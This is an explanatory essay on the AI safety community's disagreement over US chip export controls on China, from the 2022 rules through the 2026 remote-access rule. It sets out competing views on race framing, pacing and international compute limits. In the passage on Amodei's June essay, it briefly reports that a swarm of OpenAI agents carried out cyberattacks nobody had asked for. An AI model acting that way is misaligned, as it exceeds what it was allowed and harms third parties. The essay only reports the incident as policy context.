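# The AI safety community's disagreement over the US–China race and chip export controls

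## What the chip controls do and who disagrees about them

Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train and run AI models, and of the machines that make those chips. These chip export controls have divided the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers, non-profit organisations, funders and some AI company employees who believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and who work to prevent one. Some support the controls because they want American developers to have a lead that gives them time for safety work, or because governments that keep track of chips could later enforce international limits on AI. Others worry more about race framing, the description of AI development as a contest between the US and China that one side must win. They expect it to speed up the development they fear and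 make an agreement with China harder to reach.

### Why governments reach for chips

AI developers need compute, the computing power that trains and runs their models, as well as data, algorithms and skilled people. Governments have little control over most of these, because algorithms and data cross borders as files and researchers can move. Chips, however, are physical objects, and a single high-end Nvidia chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. The largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of them, so a company that wants to train a leading model has to place orders that are hard to hide.

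The supply of AI chips also depends on a few firms. The American company Nvidia designs most of the AI chips sold outside China, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of those. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch firm and the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The US government can apply its chip controls to factories in Taiwan because it claims jurisdiction over certain goods that foreign firms make with American technology.

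The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, controls chip exports by requiring licences. How strict a requirement is depends on how officials review applications. They may judge each one on its merits ("case by case") or start from a presumption of denial, which some lawyers regard as effectively a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The Bureau also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that nobody may supply with US-controlled goods without a licence.

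Export controls on chips do not automatically prevent remote access. A Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet and train a model there without importing anything. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists "third-party computing" among the parts of the supply chain that stayed open to Chinese firms, and the US government took four years to address remote access.

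### The rules from 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to require licences for advanced AI chips bound for China and for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers. To limit China's ability to make its own chips, it also required licences for suppliers to equip Chinese plants that produced logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, and for Americans to help such plants. The Bureau's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gave the reasons for the rules: China was using these technologies to build weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) reported that, at a briefing six days later, the Bureau tied the rules to a broader aim of keeping "as large of a lead as possible", a phrase from the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan.

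The first version of the controls covered only chips that combined high processing performance with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower links. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link-speed test and added one for performance density (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). It also extended the licence requirement to companies anywhere that are headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo, which stopped Chinese firms from buying through foreign subsidiaries. The Bureau asked for public comments on chip rental but did not restrict it.

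In January 2025, during its last days, the Biden administration issued the far broader AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted every country into licensing tiers. Industry and several allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

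By then policy on individual chips had started to swing back and forth. Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall just within the 2023 limits. The administration blocked it in April 2025, then said three months later that it would grant licences, as Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* recounts. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200, its second-best AI chip, with 25% going to the US government. The administration collects this money as an import tariff when the chips pass through the US for testing. The Congressional Research Service considers the legality of this arrangement debatable, since the law on export controls forbids fees connected with licences and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

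The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. It moved the H200 and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with conditions:

- The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the volume shipped to customers for use in the US.
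- An independent American laboratory must check the chips' specifications before export.
- The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

In July, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. China's own import licensing caused part of the delay. The first deliveries under those licences, to ByteDance and Tencent, came only in August, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Sales then increased, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in a single quarter before it stopped shipping them in November, as Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*.

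The November 2026 rule finally dealt with renting. Its stated purpose, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. (Under a recent executive order, US regulations write "super intelligence" where everyone else writes "artificial intelligence". The phrase does not refer here to AI far beyond human ability, which is what safety researchers mean by superintelligence.)

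Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know that it will supply a significant volume of compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The same applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Officials will review applications case by case, so this is not an outright ban. Recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

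The Bureau decides what counts as significant using a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies the number of operations a chip performs per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold is 12 million for one data centre or a linked group of them. An H200 scores about 15,800, so a Chinese customer could still rent roughly 760 without triggering the requirement. That is a useful amount of compute for research, but a tiny fraction of what leading developers use to train their largest models.

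The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which nobody had ever enforced.

As of early December 2026, sales to China of chips more powerful than the H200 class still face a presumption of denial. The H200 and weaker chips formally remain eligible for case-by-case review, since the Bureau's summary of the November rule lists no change to it, but Nvidia has stopped selling them to China. The remote access rule took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so companies must already comply, but the Bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still revise it. Data centres that already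 served Chinese customers above the threshold have until mid-February, 90 days after the rule took effect, to obtain a licence.

### Megaspeed

Four days after the remote access rule took effect, the Bureau filed a notice adding Singapore-based Megaspeed and six related firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send these firms any US-controlled item, and officials will refuse applications by default.

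The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to its joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed together that month, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Liang (2026) reported in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* that both the American and the Singaporean inquiries were still open when the United States blacklisted the company.

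Officials based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion to unauthorised users. They did not state that any diversion had happened, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) stresses, so the case does not yet prove smuggling. About seventeen months passed between the inspection and the listing, which gives some idea of the pace of enforcement. The Department of Justice also cites six other investigations, in which prosecutors accuse seventeen defendants of smuggling chips worth billions of dollars. The government presents these cases as a success, but if the charges are right, they are also a sign of how much smuggling the controls failed to stop.

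### The safety community's part in the 2022 rules

The clearest link between the safety community and the controls is Jason Matheny. He worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival, and later directed IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. In 2019 he founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), then the largest funder of AI safety work. The centre's analysts, notably Saif Khan, identified where China's chip industry depended on the US and its allies, and argued for controls on chip-making equipment. In 2021 Matheny joined the Biden White House in a senior role on technology and national security. Khan and Tarun Chhabra, who had also worked at the centre, went to the National Security Council. Matheny left to run the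 RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, a few months before the rules came out.

The safety community's influence on the controls is easy to overstate. People with ties to the community supplied expertise, and some held relevant posts, but the first Trump administration had already restricted chip supplies to the Chinese company Huawei, and both parties were suspicious of China. In 2022 officials cited weapons and surveillance as reasons for the controls. In the 2026 remote access rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. Neither set of reasons includes the central fear of AI safety, that people might lose control of the AI systems they build.

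### Two separate questions

People hold every combination of views on whether to restrict chips and whether to describe AI as a race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants to keep advanced chips from China and thinks the US must win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of AI-caused extinction for more than two decades, wants tight limits on chips everywhere, including the US, and believes a race to superintelligence would kill the winner along with everyone else.

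Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, accepted the race with China but opposed the chip controls. In April he said that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (quoted in Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). The technology executive Alvin Graylin has argued that nobody can win an AI arms race. He rejects the race with China and also criticizes the controls.

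The US government has also used the same goal to justify opposite policies. In 2022 it restricted chip exports in the name of America's lead. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed the restrictions and called this necessary "to ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. If the same goal can justify both selling the H200 and withholding it, someone's belief in a race is a poor guide to which chips they would sell.

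People who support the same chip controls can therefore have different goals. Technopolis News says China hawks, who see China above all as a strategic rival, back the controls to deny Chinese developers compute and preserve the American lead. The hawks treat that lead as the goal, while some safety advocates want it for what it could provide, such as time to slow down and test dangerous systems. Other safety advocates care less about the lead than about being able to count and limit chips. Hawks and safety advocates can lobby for the same bill and still disagree about slowing down once the US is comfortably ahead, because the hawks would have no reason to do so.

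Nvidia and the safety-minded critics of race framing can both sound like advocates of a softer line on China. Nvidia's case is basically commercial. It wants to sell chips, and it argues that American influence grows when the world runs on American hardware. That argument could be correct whatever the motive, but it doesn't address the worry that AI is advancing too fast in both countries. A critic with that worry might welcome a deal under which the US and China each bought fewer chips, which would reduce Nvidia's sales in both markets.

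## The case for controls as a lead or as a step to international limits

One safety argument for chip controls is that they preserve a lead that buys time, and the other is that they lay the groundwork for international limits. The two are easy to confuse because both are reasons to keep chips from China today. But a longer lead, measured here in months of model capability, requires more American chips, while limits on everyone would mean fewer.

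### Aschenbrenner's healthy lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a lead in June 2024, in the *Situational Awareness* chapter "The Free World Must Prevail". He expects developers to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do) and then use it for AI research. This would speed up progress so sharply that superintelligence would soon follow, a process he calls an intelligence explosion. He thinks whoever built superintelligence first would have a decisive military advantage, even over a rival with nuclear weapons.

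Aschenbrenner considers a close race extremely dangerous because so much would be at stake. If the US led by two months, he argues, it would rush through the intelligence explosion for fear that China might finish first, and nobody would dare to stop and check whether people could still control the new systems. He thinks developers may need to wait six months at a critical point, or move a large share of their compute from improving AI to making it safe. They could use part of a two-year lead to do so.

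Aschenbrenner calls the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that the US and the Soviet Union could reduce their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. In AI, a secret head start of a few months might be decisive, and both countries would be tempted to cheat. He would therefore offer China a deal only when the US was clearly going to win. The US would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the technology's spread.

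Aschenbrenner praises the chip controls but doesn't rely on them. He thought China might well make enough of its own chips and build power stations faster than the US, and he was more worried that Chinese spies would steal algorithms or finished models from poorly guarded American companies. He also expected the US government to treat AI increasingly as a security matter. Dubach points out in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that the government has since moved the other way, loosening export controls and making commercial deals.

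### Amodei from DeepSeek to pacing

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, came to a similar position in stages. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, and many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei disagreed in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, defending the controls chiefly on military grounds. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that if China couldn't get that many chips, only the US and its allies would have such systems, at least at first, and they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

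Soon afterwards Amodei connected the lead to safety in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. Opponents of AI regulation often say that China will jump ahead if the US slows down, and Amodei called that "absolutely correct". He proposed using export controls to create a margin. If the US were two years ahead, he suggested, it could perhaps spend six months of that time making its systems safe. He added that the plan might be futile.

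Anthropic has pressed for tighter controls ever since. Tarun Chhabra, who was on the National Security Council when the 2022 rules came out, later joined the company. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to chips and chip-making tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

In *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, Anthropic argues that the US and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. They would have to stop chip smuggling, close off remote access and prevent distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's main fear is that the Chinese Communist Party would use a lead for repression and military power. It also expects a close contest to push companies into releasing models without proper testing and to make governments reluctant to regulate. But it cautions that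 calling the competition a "race" can wrongly suggest that at some point one country will have won for good.

Anthropic did not explain in that paper how the US would use the time. In the scenario it hopes for, the American lead is still growing in 2028, and the company does not set any of it aside for slowing down. That should worry anyone who supports a lead because it can be used for safety.

In a June essay on AI policy, Amodei wrote that measures such as transparency laws and chip controls were all that had felt politically possible, but were "not enough". Two developments then persuaded him to go further. AI was speeding up the development of more capable AI (recursive self-improvement), and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI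 capability, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei wrote that an "extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. First, AI companies would give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with their governments' help. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

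Until that last step succeeds, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, as *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarizes Amodei's argument. If they slow down more than that, Chinese projects could pull ahead, and Amodei expects those projects to take safety risks that American companies avoid. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he therefore also asked the US government to stop the sale of powerful AI chips and chip-making equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access.

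He held the same position in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls" and rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

### What a six-month delay costs

In Amodei's example, the US is 24 months ahead, meaning that Chinese developers will need 24 months to match what American models can do today. If American developers then spend six months on safety and make no progress on capabilities, while China continues at its usual speed, the lead falls to a still comfortable 18 months.

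The same six-month delay would use up a six-month lead. American developers would have done their safety work, but they would be level with China and under the pressure that the lead was supposed to relieve. With Aschenbrenner's two-month lead, they would finish four months behind.

Amodei wants a delay longer than six months. Anthropic hopes the US will have a lead of one to two years by 2028. A one-year delay could use up that whole lead, and a two-year delay would. In May 2026, Anthropic put the lead at "at least several months", which is probably too short for even a one-year delay unless China slows down too.

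Even if China didn't agree to slow down, chip controls could hold back its developers while American ones wait. This may be how Amodei can promise that pacing won't sacrifice the American lead. If China moved at half its usual speed during a six-month American delay, a six-month lead would shrink to three months instead of disappearing.

If Chinese companies stay close by distilling American models, the US will struggle to build a long lead. But slowing American companies would also leave China with weaker models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal, which *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) counts as one of the benefits of a slowdown. Outright theft of a finished model, however, could wipe out a lead of any length overnight.

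### Has anyone spent the lead on safety?

The plan also assumes that American developers will use their lead for safety. Anthropic provided a small test of this in November 2026, when Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data.

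Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development. His *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) reports that, in the project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continued, and researchers can use what they learn in the meantime in the next model.

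As an experiment, Amodei also committed Anthropic to waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. He would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such waits would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). They found modest delays, because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

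Larsen and Dean (2026) make a much stricter proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They would cap the share of compute that companies may use to make AI more capable, and have independent auditors check the figures.

| Measure | Modelled effect | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities 2–3 days later | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before using new models for AI research | Superintelligence 37 days later | Gould and Bostock |
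| 60-day wait | Superintelligence 126 days later | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work 3.5–5 months later | Lifland |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion about a year later | Larsen and Dean |

These figures all come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they aren't independent, and Lifland stresses how uncertain his are. Their order of magnitude is still informative. Anthropic's pretraining delay provides less than 1% of the extra year that Amodei wants. It also barely affects the US lead, because a delay at one company doesn't slow its American competitors.

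Anthropic's 14-day wait showed that a leading developer will give up some time voluntarily. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, compares the wait to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

This dispute stems from a disagreement about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Amodei believes that developers can make the risks "very small" if they make the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without really arguing for it. Lifland thinks safety will take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China. If Lifland is right, even a well-used lead won't be enough, and the US will need an agreement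 with China.

### Yudkowsky's limits on everyone

In March 2023 more than a thousand researchers and executives signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought this far too weak. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, which *Time* published that month, he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs:

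- Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the type of chip most developers use to train AI.
- They would set a ceiling on the compute that anyone may use to train an AI system, and lower it over the years.
- There would be no exceptions for governments or militaries.
- Governments would track every GPU sold.
- They would make international agreements to keep banned work from moving abroad, and would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.
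- They would "frame nothing as a conflict between national interests".

The ceiling on training compute has to fall because algorithms improve. If developers needed half as much compute each year for the same result, governments would have to halve the ceiling annually just to hold capabilities steady.

US controls on China aim to keep the ratio of American to Chinese compute high. If American developers had ten times as much compute as Chinese ones, and the US then doubled its supply while China's stayed the same, the controls would look like a success. Yudkowsky would call this a failure, because the largest training run in the world could now be twice as big. US rules put no ceiling on American training runs, and the January 2026 rule even protected American customers' place in the queue for chips. Yudkowsky also wrote that if the US acted first, China would need to see that it wasn't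 seeking an advantage, but officials who defend the controls as a way to keep America's lead are telling China that it is.

The controls could still help someone with Yudkowsky's aims. Officials have had to learn who makes advanced chips, who buys them and, since November 2026, who rents them abroad. Inspectors would need the same information to enforce a worldwide ceiling. They would also need records of chips inside the US, which the export rules don't require.

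Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has since turned his list into a detailed proposal. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI argued that governments should build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI development. They also considered a US national project to reach superintelligence first and judged its risks unacceptable. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, suggested that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring, a very low threshold.

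In November 2025 Scher and colleagues published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty for a coalition led jointly by the US and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4, and monitor those above 10²². They would move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into declared facilities, monitor chip factories and prohibit some kinds of AI research.

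Under MIRI's proposal, a country's access to chips would depend on whether it had joined the agreement and accepted monitoring. If China did so, it could buy chips for declared facilities on the same terms as the US, while countries that stayed outside would find chips hard to obtain. Export controls would remain, but to penalize countries that refuse the limits rather than to keep one country ahead. The draft acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

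International limits would also be hard to verify. Inspectors could use a register of chips to locate them, but not to determine whether their owner is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Leicht and Singer (2026) call the science of verifying such things "nascent" in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* The groundwork could also lose its value if the controls encourage China to build a chip industry that the US and its allies can't supply and whose chips they can't count.

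### Do the controls help to get a deal?

Supporters of both arguments often say that chip controls give the US leverage over China. Anthropic expects talks on AI safety to go best when the US has a large lead in capabilities, and Aschenbrenner thinks China will negotiate once it knows it can't win.

Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, doubt that China would accept such terms, arguing that it will never sign a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They still want the US to pressure China by threatening to throttle trade, but the goal they propose is a deal that binds both countries.

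A threat of this kind works best before the US carries it out. This is one reason some critics of the controls think the US should have offered China an agreement first and withheld chips only if it refused. Lifland favours a similar order for the future, although he is willing to slow China down. He thinks the US should pause its own AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. The US would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. It would then go as slowly as it safely could and look for ways to hold China back.

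Other critics say the controls are a poor bargaining tool. The US can trade them away only if it is willing to lift them, and Amodei, for example, wants to keep them even while the two countries coordinate. Under his approach, China would gain no chips by agreeing to limits, though it might still agree because it feared AI or expected to lose the race. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by giving China access to chips, under monitoring, if it joins.

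Defenders of the controls reply that easing them unilaterally doesn't make a deal more likely, because the US gets nothing in return for something China might have made concessions to get. The H200 decision comes closest to testing this. None of the conditions the US attached to those sales required China to do anything about AI safety. China held up many of the chips, and in September its government dismissed Amodei's call for pacing.

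That same month, however, President Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, and the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. It's hard to say what the easing contributed. The US was still withholding its most powerful chips at the time, so strict controls evidently don't rule out every agreement. But a hotline requires very little of either country compared with a ceiling on training.

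Leicht and Singer suggest that China's position may depend less on chips than on what Chinese companies find in their own models. They think the position could change as those companies begin to see evidence of catastrophic risk.

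## The case that talk of a race makes AI more dangerous

Critics of race framing think China's position also depends on what Americans say about China, and they fear a self-fulfilling prophecy. In this scenario, American politicians and executives declare that China is racing to build AGI. The US government then drops safety rules because they would slow American companies down, and urges those companies to go faster. Officials in Beijing conclude that the US wants lasting dominance and push their own developers to speed up. The result is a real race, even if there wasn't one when the Americans started talking about it.

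Something similar happened in the late 1950s, when American politicians campaigned on a "missile gap", claiming that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the US. The Soviet Union had fewer, but the US built about a thousand over the following decade, and the Soviet Union then built more than a thousand of its own.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see no public sign that China is trying to beat the US to superintelligence, but think it may feel compelled to try if the race narrative takes hold. Like earlier arms races, this one could end in defeat or war, but it could also end with people losing control of AI. They expect a race to take time and money away from alignment research, encourage secrecy and make joint safety work harder.

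Some evidence suggests that talk of a race is already making it harder to argue for caution in China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one anecdote, and it concerns the rhetoric rather than the chip controls.

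There is less evidence that China has sped up in response. A May 2026 article in Lawfare argued that tighter controls strengthen the incentives that tie Chinese AI companies to the state, but such ties fall short of a government-led race to build AGI.

### The race as an argument against regulation

The first step of the prophecy, citing China as a reason for weaker US rules, is much easier to document. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives examples going back to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would make the US fall behind Chinese competitors.

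In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. A campaign website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In August 2025 the firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million. One of its aims is to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

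OpenAI used the argument even more freely. Its comments on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it for every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. According to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman sought billions of dollars of public funding for OpenAI in 2017 by telling American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

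These examples show that companies used the argument, but not that it worked. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but his main stated objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by the risk of their uses. Companies that dislike regulation would probably have fought the bill even if they couldn't have cited China.

Transformer has its own ties to the AI safety community. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds the Tarbell Center, where the article's author is a resident journalist. The author wrote the underlying research with Transformer's editor and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an academic who studies AI risk. It's hard to say which way the funding might bias the article, because the article also criticizes the influence of organisations with the same funder. Rendall and colleagues also rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh for the claim that the race narrative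 comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors", so the two sources aren't independent.

### Is China racing to AGI?

China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The government wants to spread AI through industry, mainly to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. In its 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, it promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but doesn't commit to getting there first. The Chinese term for AGI is also closer to "general-purpose AI". The government hasn't pooled the country's compute either, which a state-led AGI project would probably require.

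Hao Chen, a researcher at Harvard's Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia, argues that talk of a race hides this strategy of spreading AI through the economy. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI, similarly says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* that Chinese developers are less interested than Americans in recursive self-improvement or when AGI will arrive, and more interested in useful products.

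Some company heads are more ambitious. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they are pursuing AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's Eddie Wu described AGI as a starting point on the way to superintelligence. Other prominent figures doubt the American route to AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, thinks AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world.

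Chinese companies also spend much less than American ones. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because Zhipu is a fairly small company. Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, for AI and cloud computing over three years, but American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

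The low spending could reflect the chip controls or a view of AI that the Communist Party already held before them. Kwan Yee Ng, also of Concordia AI, says it wouldn't make sense for Chinese developers to bet everything on scale, because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If so, China may look relaxed about AGI partly because the controls have made racing too expensive, and defenders of the controls could call that a success. But Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, says the AI+ Initiative closely matches how the Party saw AI six years ago, before the controls existed.

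The evidence so far suggests that some Chinese companies want AGI, while their government mostly wants economic growth. Americans who say that China is racing to AGI are therefore treating the companies' ambitions as state policy. However, public documents can't rule out a secret project, and plans can change.

### Treating AI as a threat to the nation

Several critiques of Aschenbrenner draw on Nathan Sears, a political scientist who asked why great powers act together against some threats to humanity and not others. His explanation centres on national securitisation, which means treating an issue as a threat to one nation that justifies emergency measures by that nation, rather than as a threat to humanity. Sears found that when this view of a danger prevailed, governments generally failed to deal with it together.

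He counted agreements on nuclear proliferation and biological weapons among the successes. The failures he listed included climate change and a 1946 US proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union wouldn't give up its bomb programme while the US still had bombs. Both governments treated the weapon as a matter of national survival, and the plan collapsed.

Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, questions some of these classifications. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield also suggests counting the superpowers' agreement to limit defences against ballistic missiles as another success.

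Aschenbrenner's critics recognise the pattern in *Situational Awareness*, where "national security" appears 31 times and "humanity" six. They also see a practical problem with his plan to build a lead and then use part of it to make AI safe. The US would have to treat AI as a matter of national survival until it was far ahead, then persuade the same security officials to relax. The US started the Manhattan Project because it feared a German atomic bomb, but continued after learning that Germany was nowhere near having one.

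Rendall and colleagues doubt that the US government would use a lead over China for safety, because the Trump administration has shown so little concern about misaligned AI. In September 2026 Trump called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax", according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

It is unclear how far Sears's cases apply to AI, because there are only about ten and the effect of the framing is hard to separate from that of the stakes. Countries could agree to phase out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer partly because substitutes existed and nobody expected those chemicals to win a war. Superintelligence looks much more like nuclear weapons, which makes agreement harder however people describe the technology. But no country has superintelligence yet, so neither side would have to give up a weapon it already owned. Rendall has extended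 Sears's argument in a study of nuclear weapons, but in *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in* he says only that its lessons "possibly" apply to AI.

The critics also have to explain who would protect humanity instead. Some safety advocates dislike Aschenbrenner's framing but now think national security officials may be the only people who can persuade a government hostile to regulation.

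Some critics reject Aschenbrenner's framing but share his support for chip export controls. They argue that a US victory wouldn't guarantee anyone's security, because other countries would band together against a dominant America and its lead might not last. They say the US might then have to enforce AI safety by military threats. They favor robust export controls, alongside cooperation with China, as one of several ways to restrict dangerous capabilities. But they object to treating every advance in AI as a national security matter, which they fear will push China to develop AI independently and perhaps less safely.

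### A race with no winner

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing by using the assumptions of people who favour it. They assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the US could finish.

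The authors see only three ways for the US to avoid a serious risk of war:

- China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing.
- The US might keep the project secret, which is unlikely given the chips and electricity it would need.
- China might hold off because it still expected to win, but then the race would be close, and the US would have no lead to use for safety.

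Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead has a serious problem, because the larger and more obvious that lead is, the more reason China would have to attack.

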